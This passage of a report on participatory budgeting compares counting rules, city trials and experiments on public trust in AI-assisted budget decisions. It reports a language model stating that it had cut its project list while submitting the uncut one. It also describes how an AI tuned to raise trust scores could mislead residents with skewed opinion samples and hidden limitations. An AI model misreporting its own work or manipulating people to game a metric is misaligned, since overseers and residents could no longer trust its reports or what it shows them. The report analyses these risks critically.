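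Residents could consent to an AI proxy by opting in, inspecting its choices and correcting them. A city that contacts residents for permission could also give them a ballot at the same time. Choosing up to five projects from a list of 20 takes a few minutes a year, so a proxy would save very little effort. The case for a proxy would be stronger if residents had to decide hundreds of spending questions. It is weaker for people the city can't reach, because they can't opt in.

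If one in ten residents voted and the city added an AI proxy for everyone else, predictions would outnumber real votes by nine to one. Residents who disliked the result could persuade more of their neighbours to vote and still be outvoted by predictions that had not changed. Some would reasonably stop voting, which would leave even fewer real choices to train the model on.

Proxies could be useful without counting as votes. Their predictions might show that people in one neighbourhood would probably have changed the result if they had voted, and organisers could then send canvassers there before the next ballot. If the canvassers found that residents wanted something else, the city would learn that the model was wrong before spending any money based on its predictions.

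## How the counting rule divides a contested budget

A city needs a rule to turn ballots into a list of winning projects, whether it counts only real ballots or adds predicted ones. The choice of rule matters most when groups of voters want different things. Most cities use a greedy rule, and a few have tried the Method of Equal Shares.

### The two rules, step by step

The formal problem consists of n voters, a set of projects, a cost c(p) for each project p, and a budget b. On an approval ballot, each voter i marks a set of projects, Aᵢ. A counting rule takes all this and returns a set of winning projects, W, to be funded in full, whose total cost is at most b.

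The greedy rule goes through the projects in order of votes, or of votes per unit of cost, and funds each one that still fits within the budget. Choosing between these orders involves a judgement about what voters gain. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (Baychkov, Brill and Peters, 2025) distinguishes two common measures. If a voter's satisfaction is the amount of money spent on projects they approved, the greedy rule should rank projects by votes. If it is the number of approved projects that win, the rule should rank them by votes per unit of cost. Under the first measure, a $200,000 project counts for twenty times as much to its supporters as a $10,000 one, while under the second the two count equally.

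Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, proposed the Method of Equal Shares for PB, under the name "Rule X". It uses virtual money:

1. Give each voter an equal share of the budget, b/n.
2. Set aside every project whose supporters don't have enough money left between them to pay for it.
3. For each remaining project, split the cost as equally as possible among its supporters. Anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever he or she has left, and the others cover the rest.
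4. Fund the project for which the largest individual payment is lowest, and subtract the payments.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no group of supporters can afford another project.

If voter i has bᵢ left, the largest payment any supporter makes for project p is the number ρ at which the sum of min(bᵢ, ρ) over all its supporters equals the project's cost, c(p). *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a page on the designers' website, gives the example of a €50 project with five supporters, two of whom have only €5 left. Those two pay €5 each and the other three pay €13.33 each.

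The same page describes a version that funds the project with the highest "effective vote count", in which a supporter who can pay only half as much as the others counts as half a vote. This version picks the same winners when all projects cost the same, but expensive projects do better under it when costs differ.

### Five roads or two parks

Suppose the budget is 100 and every project costs 20. Of 100 voters, 60 approve five road projects and the other 40 approve two parks. Each road project gets 60 votes and each park gets 40, so the greedy rule funds all five road projects and the 40 park voters get nothing they asked for.

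Under Equal Shares, each voter starts with 1 unit of money. A road costs each of its supporters a third of a unit, and a park costs each of its supporters half a unit. The method funds roads first because they cost less per supporter. Three roads use up their supporters' money, but the park supporters still have all of theirs, which pays for both proposed parks.

If 20 park supporters stay home, the 80 remaining voters each start with 1.25. Road supporters have 75 between them, enough for three roads, and the 20 remaining park supporters have 25, enough for one park. That leaves 20 unspent. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) explains the usual remedy, which is to rerun the method with a virtual budget larger than the real one, chosen so that the winning projects use more of the real budget without exceeding it. Road supporters can afford a fourth road once each voter's share reaches 1.33,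 while a second park would need a share of 2. The city therefore builds four roads and one park.

This result is fair to the people who voted, since three-quarters of them wanted roads. Equal Shares divides money in proportion to the number of voters in each group, without any information about residents who stayed home.

A city might try to supply that information by adding AI proxies for the 20 absentees. Suppose the model misclassifies half of them as road supporters. There are now 70 ballots for roads and 30 for parks, and each voter starts with 1 again. The first run funds three roads and one park. As the shares rise, the fourth road becomes affordable when each voter has 1.14, before the second park does at 1.33. The city again builds four roads and one park, so the proxies haven't helped the absentees.

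| Ballots counted | Greedy rule | Equal Shares, first run | Equal Shares, after raising shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 voters | 5 roads | 3 roads, 2 parks | 3 roads, 2 parks |
| 20 park supporters stay home | 5 roads | 3 roads, 1 park | 4 roads, 1 park |
| Proxies for the 20, half of them wrong | 5 roads | 3 roads, 1 park | 4 roads, 1 park |
| Proxies for the 20, all correct | 5 roads | 3 roads, 2 parks | 3 roads, 2 parks |

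The second park wins as long as the model misreads no more than six of the 20 people who stayed home. They all wanted parks, so every mistake favours roads and the errors can't cancel out. Under the greedy rule, even perfect proxies would not change the result.

Equal Shares can divide a budget only if there are projects small enough to divide it into. In the town with $300,000 left, the footbridge and the paving might each cost the whole sum. If 60 per cent of voters want the bridge, their shares come to $180,000, which isn't enough. Raising everyone's share makes the bridge affordable before the paving, so the majority gets the whole budget, as it would under the greedy rule. The method doesn't carry the south side's unspent shares over to next year.

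Many cities give each district its own budget and its own vote to stop one area from taking all the money. Peters and colleagues point out that a project on a boundary then has to belong to one district, so its supporters in the other can't vote for it, and that parents or cyclists who live all over the city can't combine their votes. Equal Shares doesn't need districts, because any group of voters who approve the same projects can pool their shares of the budget.

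### What Equal Shares guarantees

The formal guarantee is called extended justified representation (EJR). *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) states it for approval ballots. Take any group of voters S and any set of projects T such that every member of S approves every project in T, and the group's part of the budget would pay for all of T:

c(T) ≤ (|S| / n) × b

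Then at least one voter i in S must approve at least as many winning projects as T contains:

|Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ |T|

In the example, S is the 40 park supporters and T is the two parks. The parks cost 40, which equals the group's share of the budget (40/100 of 100), so at least one park supporter must get two projects they approved. The greedy rule breaks this guarantee because it funds no project that any park supporter approved.

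This case shows the reasoning behind the proof. As long as all 40 supporters have at least a half left, they can buy a park by paying a half each, so the method won't charge any of them more than a half for another project. The first supporter to fall below a half must therefore have paid for at least two projects, both of which they approved. If no supporter falls below a half, the method can't stop until it has bought both parks.

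According to *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026), Equal Shares is the only known rule that meets EJR for approval ballots and can be computed fast enough for large votes. The version based on effective votes has a slightly weaker guarantee, which is measured in money and holds "up to one project". At least one member of the group must get as much approved spending as T would have provided, or be close enough that one more approved project would take them past that amount.

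EJR guarantees this much to only one member of each group. Giving it to every member would be better, but for some sets of ballots no affordable list of projects could do so. The guarantee is also weak for groups whose wishes overlap without matching. Suppose 40 people want sports facilities, and each approves two of the three on the ballot, but not all approve the same two. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) notes that a group's part of the budget might buy a set of projects that greatly benefits every member, although no single project is valuable to all of them. Peters and colleagues found a rule that protects such groups, but it takes too long to compute for a real city.

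### What it costs

In the example, five roads with 60 approvals each receive 300 approvals in total. Three roads and two parks receive 260, or 13 per cent fewer. Supporters of the greedy rule can fairly say that Equal Shares gives up some total satisfaction to spread the rest more evenly.

Baychkov and colleagues worked out how large this loss can be. If the cheapest project costs c_min and the most expensive c_max, Equal Shares always achieves at least this fraction of the highest possible total:

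2√(c_min / b) − (c_min + c_max) / b

With a budget of $1 million and projects costing between $10,000 and $30,000, the formula gives 0.16, while the greedy rule is guaranteed to achieve 0.97. Baychkov and colleagues also proved that, when money measures satisfaction, no rule with the same kind of guarantee can do much better than Equal Shares in the worst case.

The loss from using a proportional rule is much smaller in real votes. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) reports how several rules performed on ballots from past PB votes, including 225 approval votes with at least 1,000 voters each. Measured by money spent on approved projects, the greedy rule reached 97 per cent of the highest possible total, and Equal Shares reached 80 per cent after spending the leftover money. Measured by the number of approved projects, both reached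 98 per cent. The size of the loss therefore depends largely on whether an expensive project counts for more than a cheap one.

Leftover money is a bigger practical problem than the example suggests. In real votes, Equal Shares spends on average only about 45 per cent of the budget unless a second step allocates the rest. Most cities would have trouble defending so much unspent money, so how they allocate it matters a great deal.

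*Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) identifies cases in which strict proportionality gives a poor result. In one, a 2020 vote in Helenka, Poland, the larger project cost the entire budget of 310,000 and had 403 supporters, while the smaller cost 6,000 and had 11. If the budget had been divided equally among the voters, the 403 would have been about 8,000 short, while the 11 could have paid for their project. The Method of Equal Shares would therefore have funded the small project and left 97 per cent of voters with nothing. Raising the shares would not have helped, because the budget couldn't pay for both projects. Any other rule that satisfied extended justified representation (EJR) would have given the same result.

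Papasotiropoulos and colleagues propose a variant that lets supporters overspend their shares within limits. It would handle cases like Helenka better, but it would give small groups a weaker guarantee. Such cases would probably be more common in a whole city budget than in a small project fund, because much of the money might go to a few indivisible items, such as a hospital or a tram line.

### Wieliczka, Świecie and Aarau

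In April 2023, the Polish town of Wieliczka became the first to use Equal Shares, for a fund reserved for environmental projects. Świecie, also in Poland, and Aarau followed the same year. In each case, researchers used the same ballots to work out what greedy counting would have funded.

| | Wieliczka | Świecie | Aarau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1,000,000 złoty | 1,070,000 złoty | 50,000 francs |
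| Voters | 6,586 | 2,553 | 1,703 |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 22 | 33 |
| Funded by Equal Shares | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Greedy rule would have funded | 23 | 9 | 7 |

Wieliczka used Equal Shares to count its votes, and 18 per cent of voters got none of the projects they had voted for. Under the greedy rule, the figure would have been 28 per cent (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*). The average voter got 1.61 of the projects they had voted for, instead of 1.47. Equal Shares funded 11 projects in place of four that the greedy rule would have chosen. Some of the 11 were in the south of the municipality, which would otherwise have got nothing.

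The process started with 151 złoty per voter and raised the share to 313 before the winners used up the budget. At that level, a project costing 100,000 złoty needed at least 320 supporters, and more if they had already spent some of their money on other winners. One nature trail at that price failed because many of its supporters had also voted for a more popular green space, and the trail's supporters had only 93,900 złoty left between them.

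The projects that lose out under Equal Shares are usually popular but expensive. In Aarau, a "wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular project, with points from a third of voters, but it would have taken 40 per cent of the budget. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Equal Shares funded several cheaper projects instead. Five of the city's districts also won more projects than they would have under greedy counting, and none won fewer. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, greedy counting would have chosen only citywide projects and projects in the central district.

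The rule may also change what people propose. Aarau told residents in workshops that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. The average proposal there cost 14 per cent of the budget, about half the share in a typical PB vote held under the ordinary rule. Welfare and health projects were also more common than in earlier votes elsewhere. The workshops may explain this, but so may other differences between Aarau and those cities.

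More winners also mean more projects to build. By the end of 2024, nine of Aarau's 17 winning projects were complete and five had extensions. The other three could not be carried out, mainly because of feasibility or cost.

The arithmetic in these comparisons is sound, but supporters of Equal Shares made them. Its designers analysed Wieliczka, and Pournaras and colleagues helped to design Aarau's process. They mostly counted winning projects and the voters who supported at least one. Both measures favour many small projects over a few large ones. Residents might also have voted differently if they had known the city would use the greedy rule. There is good evidence that Equal Shares spreads money among more voters and places, but weaker evidence that it makes a town better off.

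The designers' list, *Election Results*, contains only the three votes from 2023, but Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands have since used the method. *Komitee Equal Shares* adapts it for the Swiss Kultur Komitee, in which about forty residents chosen by lottery distribute roughly 400,000 francs a year to cultural projects. Members have virtual budgets as individuals and as groups, so the result reflects both private preferences and what people agreed in discussion.

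*Benefits of using the Method of Equal Shares*, also from the method's designers, reports that greedy counting in Warsaw, a larger city, systematically favoured roads and transit and disadvantaged education projects. It reports that Equal Shares reduced this bias in simulations.

### How the ballot changes the count

An approval ballot records whether someone supports a project but not how much. Peters and colleagues give an example from Paris in 2019. A €560,000 refurbishment of a sports facility won 775 votes, and €3,000 of materials for a school board-game project won 670. Taken literally, these votes mean that the refurbishment was only slightly more popular, although it cost 186 times as much. It probably mattered more to voters, but the ballot gave them no way to say so.

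Cities have tried other ballot formats. An experiment with students in Zurich, described in the AEA RCT Registry, includes six common ones, such as marking any number of projects, ranking five, or distributing ten points. When voters distribute points, as in Aarau, Equal Shares charges a project's supporters in proportion to the points they gave it, so someone who gave it four points pays twice as much as someone who gave it two.

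Fairstein (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World*, compared ballot formats and found that voters had the best experience when they approved a set number of projects. Under greedy counting, the winners depended heavily on the format and on how many people took part. Under Equal Shares, the winners hardly depended on the format and stayed much the same even when most people did not vote. This is an advantage in a contested budget because it gives officials who design the ballot less influence over the result. But as the road and park example shows, a rule that is stable at low turnout can still underfund a group whose members do not vote.

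Equal Shares works best when people vote for several projects. In Wieliczka, half of the voters chose only one, and if it lost, the method had no other project to spend their money on. Świecie therefore required everyone to choose at least three, according to *Świecie 2023*, though someone who cared about only one project might reasonably object to naming two more. Officials in Świecie also excluded any project whose share of voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. This removed one project, which would have taken 48.2 per cent of the money with support from 14.7 per cent of voters.

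### When an LLM chooses the projects

Damle and Faltings tested their LLM "social planner" on 24 small voting exercises from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each had 10 or 20 projects and about 75 voters. The table gives average results for three models from 2024 when the goal was to win the most approvals.

| What the model received | Valid answers | Score, where the greedy rule scores 1 |
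|---|---|---|
| The votes | 80% | 0.67 |
| Facts about the voters but no votes | 72% | 0.68 |
| Descriptions of voters' wishes | 75% | 0.70 |

From a fifth to more than a quarter of answers were unusable because they were in the wrong format or over budget. Another LLM had written the descriptions of voters' wishes from the actual votes, so the descriptions were probably clearer and more complete than residents' comments would be.

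The similar scores with and without votes are better explained by the models being bad at using the votes than by Damle and Faltings' more hopeful reading. The votes clearly helped Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the three models, which could handle them. It scored 0.90 with votes and 0.82 without when the instructions presented the task as an optimisation problem, and 0.88 and 0.69 when they told it to build the list from several smaller ones. One of the weaker models, given the optimisation instructions, scored only 0.51 with votes and 0.66 without, although the votes contained exactly what it needed.

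The models' written reasoning shows how they went wrong. In one case, LLaMA-3.1-70B stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget, although the greedy rule would have spent $481,400. In another case with the same budget, it listed five projects costing about $816,000, made a $200 error in adding them up, and noted that the total was over the limit. It then wrote that it had cut the list to three projects, but submitted all five.

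Almost any affordable list of projects includes something popular, so the models' scores without vote data do not show that the models inferred what each person wanted.

Today's models would very probably make far fewer such errors, and they can write and run a program instead of calculating in prose. But a model that maximised approvals without error would still fund five roads and no parks in the example, as the greedy rule does.

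### When an LLM writes the rule

Thach and colleagues instead had an LLM, GPT-4o mini, write formulas that score each project from its cost, the budget and the ballots. A program then funds projects in order of score. The researchers kept the best formulas, had the model combine or modify them, and repeated the process. They used 617 real votes held in the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, developing the formulas on small votes and testing them mostly on larger ones.

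Each formula earned credit for total satisfaction but lost a full point on any vote where its fairness score fell below a fixed threshold. To calculate the fairness score, the researchers looked at every group of voters who could afford a set of projects they all approved. They compared what the group's worst-off member got from the winning projects with what the group's own set would have given, then averaged the results. A score of 1 means no such group had a member who got less from the winning projects than the group's own set would have given.

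On the 225 large approval votes, the LLM-written formulas reached 81 per cent of the highest possible total satisfaction, measured by money, against 80 per cent for Equal Shares with its leftover money spent. The formulas scored 0.90 for fairness, against 0.93 for Equal Shares and 0.69 for the greedy rule. On smaller votes, they did slightly better than Equal Shares on satisfaction and about equally well on fairness. These are good results for formulas written by a small and now dated model.

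One formula that the LLM produced is short enough to check by hand:

score = √(votes / n) ÷ (1 + cost / b)

The formula favours cheap projects, which helps small groups who want them. A project that costs the whole budget needs about four times as many votes as one that costs almost nothing. But in the road and park example all projects cost the same, so the formula ranks them by votes and funds five roads. A rule can have a high average fairness score on past votes and still leave 40 per cent of voters with nothing, whereas the proof for Equal Shares covers every possible set of ballots.

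Thach and colleagues also tested a safer combination, in which Equal Shares chooses first and an LLM-written formula spends only the leftover money. Adding projects takes nothing away from anyone, so the guarantee still holds. On the large votes, the combination raised the fairness score to 0.94 and lowered satisfaction to 77 per cent.

The threshold deserves as much attention as the formula. A formula whose fairness score was just above the threshold was not penalized, so the search had no reason to make it any fairer. By setting the threshold, the researchers decided how much unfairness to accept in return for more total satisfaction. A resident who saw only the finished formula could not tell that they had made this decision.

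### Choosing a rule in public

A free online tool, *Method of Equal Shares* (2023), computes the winners from a file of ballots on the user's own device, so a city doesn't need an LLM for the arithmetic.

A city has to make the difficult decisions before it calculates the winners. It has to decide whether each voter should control an equal share of the money or the projects with the most support should win, whether a large project counts for more than a small one, and how to spend any money left over. Reasonable people disagree about all three, and each decision can change which projects win.

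If a budget office asked an LLM for a balanced list of projects, the model's answer would have to settle these questions, perhaps differently each time. It might list five roads and cite strong public demand, or list three roads and two parks and cite fairness. Either answer would sound sensible, and residents might not realise there had been a choice.

Wieliczka could tell the supporters of a 50,000 złoty outdoor lesson project exactly why it lost. Flis and colleagues show that these voters had 49,998 złoty left after paying for more successful projects, which was two złoty too little. The supporters could still object to the rule, but they could check the figure that decided the result.

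An LLM could help residents choose a rule by running several on the previous year's ballots and explaining in plain language who would have gained and lost under each. The city would then need to commit to a rule before the new vote opens, so that nobody can choose one based on who wins under it.

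## What makes the losing side accept a spending decision?

Under any counting rule, some people don't get what they voted for. If the footbridge wins in the town with $300,000 left, the south side might try again next year, or might decide that voting is pointless. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people accept a decision even though they wanted a different one. It depends partly on perceived legitimacy, which is how strongly people believe that a decision was fair and that they should obey it. People can misjudge fairness by trusting a rigged process or distrusting an honest one.

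### A vote in 49 Indonesian villages

The best evidence that voting itself affects acceptance comes from a trial in Indonesia in which voting had little effect on which projects won. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) describes the trial, which was part of a national programme that paid for roads, water supplies and other village infrastructure. The hamlets in each village nominated candidate projects, and the village then put forward two, a general one and one that only women chose.

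Olken then randomly assigned the villages to two ways of choosing projects. In 32 villages, representatives chose them at meetings attended by an average of about 48 people. In the other 17, all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. About 79 per cent of eligible people voted, roughly 20 times as many as went to the meetings.

Roads and bridges made up 59 per cent of the general projects in villages that voted and 61 per cent in villages that held meetings. Voting had more effect on the women's projects, moving them to poorer hamlets, although the kinds of project came closer to what village leaders preferred.

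Villagers' opinions changed far more than the projects did. Olken surveyed about five people in each village after the choice.

| Villagers who said or knew the following | Change where villages voted |
|---|---|
| The project matched their wishes | +21 percentage points |
| They would benefit from it | +18 |
| They would use it | +10 |
| They were satisfied with the programme | +13 |
| They could name the general project and its location | +19 |
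| They could name the women's project and its location | +25 |
| They planned to give labour, money or food | +17 |

The extra contributions were almost entirely labour, and people had only said they intended to make them. Fairness ratings rose less, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Approval of the village head and of Indonesia's president did not change, so voting had not made people happier with government in general.

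Voters may have got better projects in ways that a list of roads and bridges doesn't show, but this seems to explain only part of the effect. Voting did move some projects, and villagers told Olken that they would rather have a second-choice project in their own hamlet than their favourite in another. When Olken accounted for each project's type, location and fit with a person's wishes, most of the effect remained. The rise in expected benefit, for example, shrank by about a third.

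The results for the women's projects also suggest that taking part is what matters. Women's ratings of these projects' fairness rose by 7 points where women voted, while the ratings of men, who had no vote on them, rose by only 1. The increase among women is only weakly significant.

The effect on perceived fairness was about 12 points in poorer villages and close to zero in richer ones, so the result may not apply to a place like Cambridge, Massachusetts. Olken also warns that satisfaction might fade if people saw over the years that voting changed little.

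### Two readings of the result

Olken's main interpretation is that taking part is valuable in itself. People who had a say may feel more respected and see the project as theirs, even if a committee would have picked the same one.

The political scientist Donald Green, quoted by MIT News, points out that someone who thinks direct democracy is a sham could use the same finding to argue that it "brings legitimacy without changing the distribution of goods". On this reading, a vote can make people content without changing who has power and money.

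The sceptical reading is less troubling if the leaders were already choosing well. Olken told MIT News that this was plausible, but that leaders may also have been generous because outsiders were watching. Some voters may have received something the survey missed. One village head persuaded people in one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. Villagers who voted were 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them, but Olken found no systematic evidence of payments or favours.

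Suppose an AI model correctly predicts how a town would vote, and officials decide not to hold the vote. The Indonesian meetings are a rough stand-in for such a model, because they chose the same kinds of general project as the voters did. If taking part has value of its own, the town would get the same projects but lose the extra satisfaction, knowledge and willingness to help, however accurate the model was.

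If voting can satisfy people even when it doesn't change the decision, officials could misuse a model that accurately predicts how residents will vote. They could hold votes only where the model predicted a result they liked, and gain goodwill without risking their own plans. High satisfaction would then not show that residents had any control.

The vote is still needed under either reading. In the Afghan villages, where leaders and ordinary men wanted different projects, secret ballots reduced the leaders' influence. Even if a vote usually confirms what leaders would have done, it lets residents overrule them. A prediction doesn't give residents that power, because officials decide whether to follow it.

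### Hearing from the winning side

People might accept a loss more readily if they understood why others wanted something else. Fulay and colleagues tested this with their AI interviewer and their chart of people's views. They randomly assigned 181 Americans to have the interview, use the chart, do both, or do neither.

The interview lasted about 45 minutes. Those who used the chart listened to at least three other participants describe experiences relevant to the policy. Everyone voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants. They then learned that each decision had gone against their vote.

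The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the chart alone | Effect of the interview alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | no clear effect |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | no clear effect |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 | no clear effect |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 |

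An effect of 0.71 is large. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who used the chart trusted the process more than about three-quarters of those who had neither the chart nor the interview did. People's support for the policies hardly changed, so the chart did not raise trust by persuading them to support the policies.

The effect on willingness to abide by a decision, the measure closest to losers' consent, was about half as large and statistically weak. The chart also raised trust much less, by about 0.18, among people who had been through the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The same might be true of a PB delegate who has spent months on a proposal.

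The experiment also compared the chart with a weak alternative. People who did not see the chart learned little more than the result, and several complained in later interviews that they had no idea how it came about. Any reasonable explanation might therefore have produced some of the gain. The experiment can't separate the effect of hearing people's views from the effect of seeing how opinion was divided.

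### How the researchers arranged the majority

Fulay and colleagues wanted to study people on the losing side, so they selected the profiles for each participant's chart to make most people seem to disagree with that participant, rather than to show the real balance of opinion. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw average support of about 41 per cent, while opponents saw about 63 per cent.

The method was simple. Each of n profiles has a support score sᵢ, and the program gives it a weight wᵢ, which determines how likely it is to appear. The program keeps the weights as equal as possible while making the average come out at a chosen target:

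minimise Σ(wᵢ − 1/n)², where Σwᵢ = 1, Σwᵢsᵢ = target, and every wᵢ is between 0 and 1

Suppose five people have support scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which average 50. To bring the average down to 40, the program would give them weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The chart would then show a majority against the proposal, even though every profile on it was genuine.

Fulay and colleagues considered changing people's scores instead, but thought participants would lose trust if their scores did not match what they had said. The percentages were not real, and one participant suspected this until they heard their own recording, which was real, in the system.

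This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, and an honest chart might have worked just as well. But the trust that Fulay and colleagues measured was based on false information about the majority, and they did not report whether it lasted once participants learned the truth. The policies also concerned work, not public spending, and the decisions were simulated, so the losing side did not have to live with the results.

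### Decisions by officials, by AI and by both

People's view of a budget also depends on who they think drew it up. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, showed 572 members of a German online panel the same pie chart of the European Union's annual budget. One group read that politicians had set the budget, a second group read that an AI system had set it, and a third group read that AI had proposed it and politicians had approved it.

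On five-point scales, people rated AI alone about 0.35 points below politicians alone, both for the fairness of the process and for their own acceptance of the decision. The combination of AI and politicians did as well as politicians alone on both. But people thought the combination gave citizens less say. Politicians alone averaged only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' say, the combination scored about 0.26 points lower than that, and AI alone about 0.49 points lower.

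The data are from April 2019, well before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed a good deal since. The panel was also not representative. The study still shows that people can judge an identical budget differently because of who decided it.

A newer experiment found that people react as much to what they learn about an AI system as to the fact that officials use one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had about 1,200 people in the UK read descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some read about human officials, and others about AI that handled routine work and brought clear benefits. The rest read about the same benefits and one risk: that government would come to depend on the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that its workings were hard to examine.

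When people read only about the benefits of AI, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but they also felt more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions. When the description included a risk, trust was lower than it was for human officials. Forty-five per cent of people felt a loss of control with human officials, compared with 82 per cent with AI that government had come to depend on.

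The test was somewhat biased against AI, because the description of human officials included no matching warning about their failings. One trust question was also whether government makes "quick and good decisions", so a text about faster service may have raised the score directly. But the result suggests that early approval of an AI system poorly predicts what people will think once they know more about it.

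Better explanations may not be enough to keep people's support. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. The review also cites a survey across 142 countries in which 47 per cent of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35 per cent of manufacturing and service workers. The people who choose such systems may therefore overestimate how welcome the systems will be.

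None of these experiments compared AI with a public vote. Losing a say might matter more in participatory budgeting, because having a say is the main thing the process offers. Participants interviewed by Fulay and colleagues generally accepted AI for collecting and summarising views, but not for making the final decision.

### Which counting rules seem fair

Voters may accept a loss more easily if they think the counting rule is fair. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) had 180 students in Zurich vote on 24 projects in a fictional participatory budgeting programme. The students tried six kinds of ballot and clearly preferred ranking five projects. They thought ranking projects or distributing ten points captured their wishes best.

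The students then compared two sets of winning projects, one chosen by the greedy rule and one by the Method of Equal Shares, under the neutral names "Method A" and "Method B". One group read how the rules worked. A second saw how much each rule had funded of what voters wanted, and how many voters got at least one project. A third saw how each rule divided the money among districts and kinds of project, compared with how the votes were divided. After these explanations, the students judged Equal Shares fairer than the greedy rule.

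The neutral names strengthen the design. But one of the researchers, Dominik Peters, helped to invent Equal Shares, and the third group's graphs used the standard the method is designed to meet. The students also had nothing to lose, since nobody was going to build the projects.

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that after a real vote in Aarau, even voters whose projects lost preferred Equal Shares to the greedy rule and found it fairer. This is the most direct evidence that a counting rule can win losers' consent. The evidence is limited, though, because Pournaras advocates such methods and only 808 people answered the survey after the vote. No voters in Aarau actually lost under the greedy rule, so they were comparing Equal Shares with a hypothetical result.

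The choice of rule also changes who loses. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) compared Equal Shares with the greedy rule on 35 votes from 2019 to 2022. Equal Shares raised satisfaction among the minority whom the greedy rule served worst, but lowered it among the majority. A city that switches to Equal Shares may therefore have fewer people who get nothing, but more who ask why a popular project lost to several smaller ones.

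*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* also concludes that Equal Shares is harder to explain than the greedy rule. A city can partly make up for this by giving the losing side the exact figures, as Wieliczka could do for the lesson project that fell two złoty short.

### Unbuilt projects, small funds and abandoned programmes

These experiments and surveys mostly measure what people think soon after a decision, but residents in a real programme also see what happens next. The villagers in Olken's trial gave their answers before they knew whether their project would be funded. A later round of decisions funded only 23 of the 98 proposals from the 49 villages, and Olken did not measure how people felt about the vote after that.

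Mexico City's records show that winning projects can also go unbuilt. The people of La Guadalupe got neither of the projects they chose, so even the winning side had to accept going without.

These records don't measure trust, but it is reasonable to infer that residents lost it. One participant told Fulay and colleagues about reading up on policies for ordinary elections, voting, and then feeling that "none of it even mattered". A resident whose project wins the vote but is never carried out has more reason to feel that way.

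A small fund can make losing easier to accept because little is at stake, but it can also make taking part seem a waste of time. Cambridge's fund came to about $98 for each person who voted in March 2026. Officials cut the fund by half for the next cycle, so it will come to about $49 per voter if the same number vote. Residents may reasonably conclude that they had no vote on the most important decision, the size of the fund.

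Whole participatory budgeting programmes can easily end. In Brazil, even Porto Alegre gave up its process after 28 years, and most other cities that adopted one have dropped it too.

Losers' consent depends partly on whether the programme will continue, because the promise of another chance is one of the best reasons to accept a loss. Residents of the south side can wait for their paving if there will be another vote next year, but not if a new mayor is likely to cancel the programme.

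The Brazilian record doesn't show whether ending participatory budgeting caused distrust or resulted from it. Mayors may have ended popular programmes to regain control of the money, or closed ones that residents had already stopped attending. Explaining the last vote better would not have solved either problem. A city with a backlog of unbuilt projects would probably gain more trust by building them than by buying software to explain its decisions.

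### Why acceptance is a poor target for AI

A city could ask residents after each decision how much they trusted the process, and train or adjust an AI system to raise the score. The experiments show several ways the system could do this without making anything fairer. It could show people a selection of genuine opinions that exaggerates the size of the majority. It could describe its benefits without mentioning that nobody can appeal. It could recommend holding votes on questions where every likely result suits officials.

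Fulay and colleagues used false majorities deliberately, for research. A system rewarded for trust might start doing the same without anyone intending it, because charts with a clear majority earned better ratings. Each profile would still be accurate, so a check for invented quotations would not catch the problem.

Low trust can also be justified. Wuttke and colleagues found that people trusted government less when they read that they could not effectively challenge an AI system's decisions. The right response is to let people appeal those decisions, but if trust were the only goal, hiding the problem would work just as well.

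An average trust score can hide a fall in trust among the losers. Suppose 60 per cent of residents win and their trust rises by one point, while the other 40 per cent lose and their trust falls by one. The average rises by 0.2, even though the losers have become less willing to accept the decision. Fulay and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only people who had lost. A city could at least report results for winners and losers separately.

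Starke and Lünich's participants rated the same budget lower when AI had decided it, and they might do the same to a list of projects that served them better. A city that avoided everything people distrust could therefore make the opposite mistake and give up useful tools, such as a program that finds errors in cost estimates.

Trust surveys are still useful because a process that most losers reject is unlikely to last. A city should read them alongside facts that don't depend on opinion, such as whether the count followed the published rule, how many winning projects exist a year later, and how many appeals succeeded. It could also tell a random sample of residents exactly how the AI chose what to show them, then survey them again. If their trust fell sharply, it had depended on their not knowing how the AI made those choices.

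## When should AI leave a disagreement to people?

The process has to produce a budget, however much people trust it. When residents disagree, an AI system that helps a city with its spending can resolve the dispute by recommending one list of projects, or defer by laying out the disagreement and handing the question to a named human procedure. Philosophers have debated a similar choice for decades, mostly as it applies to judges and health services.

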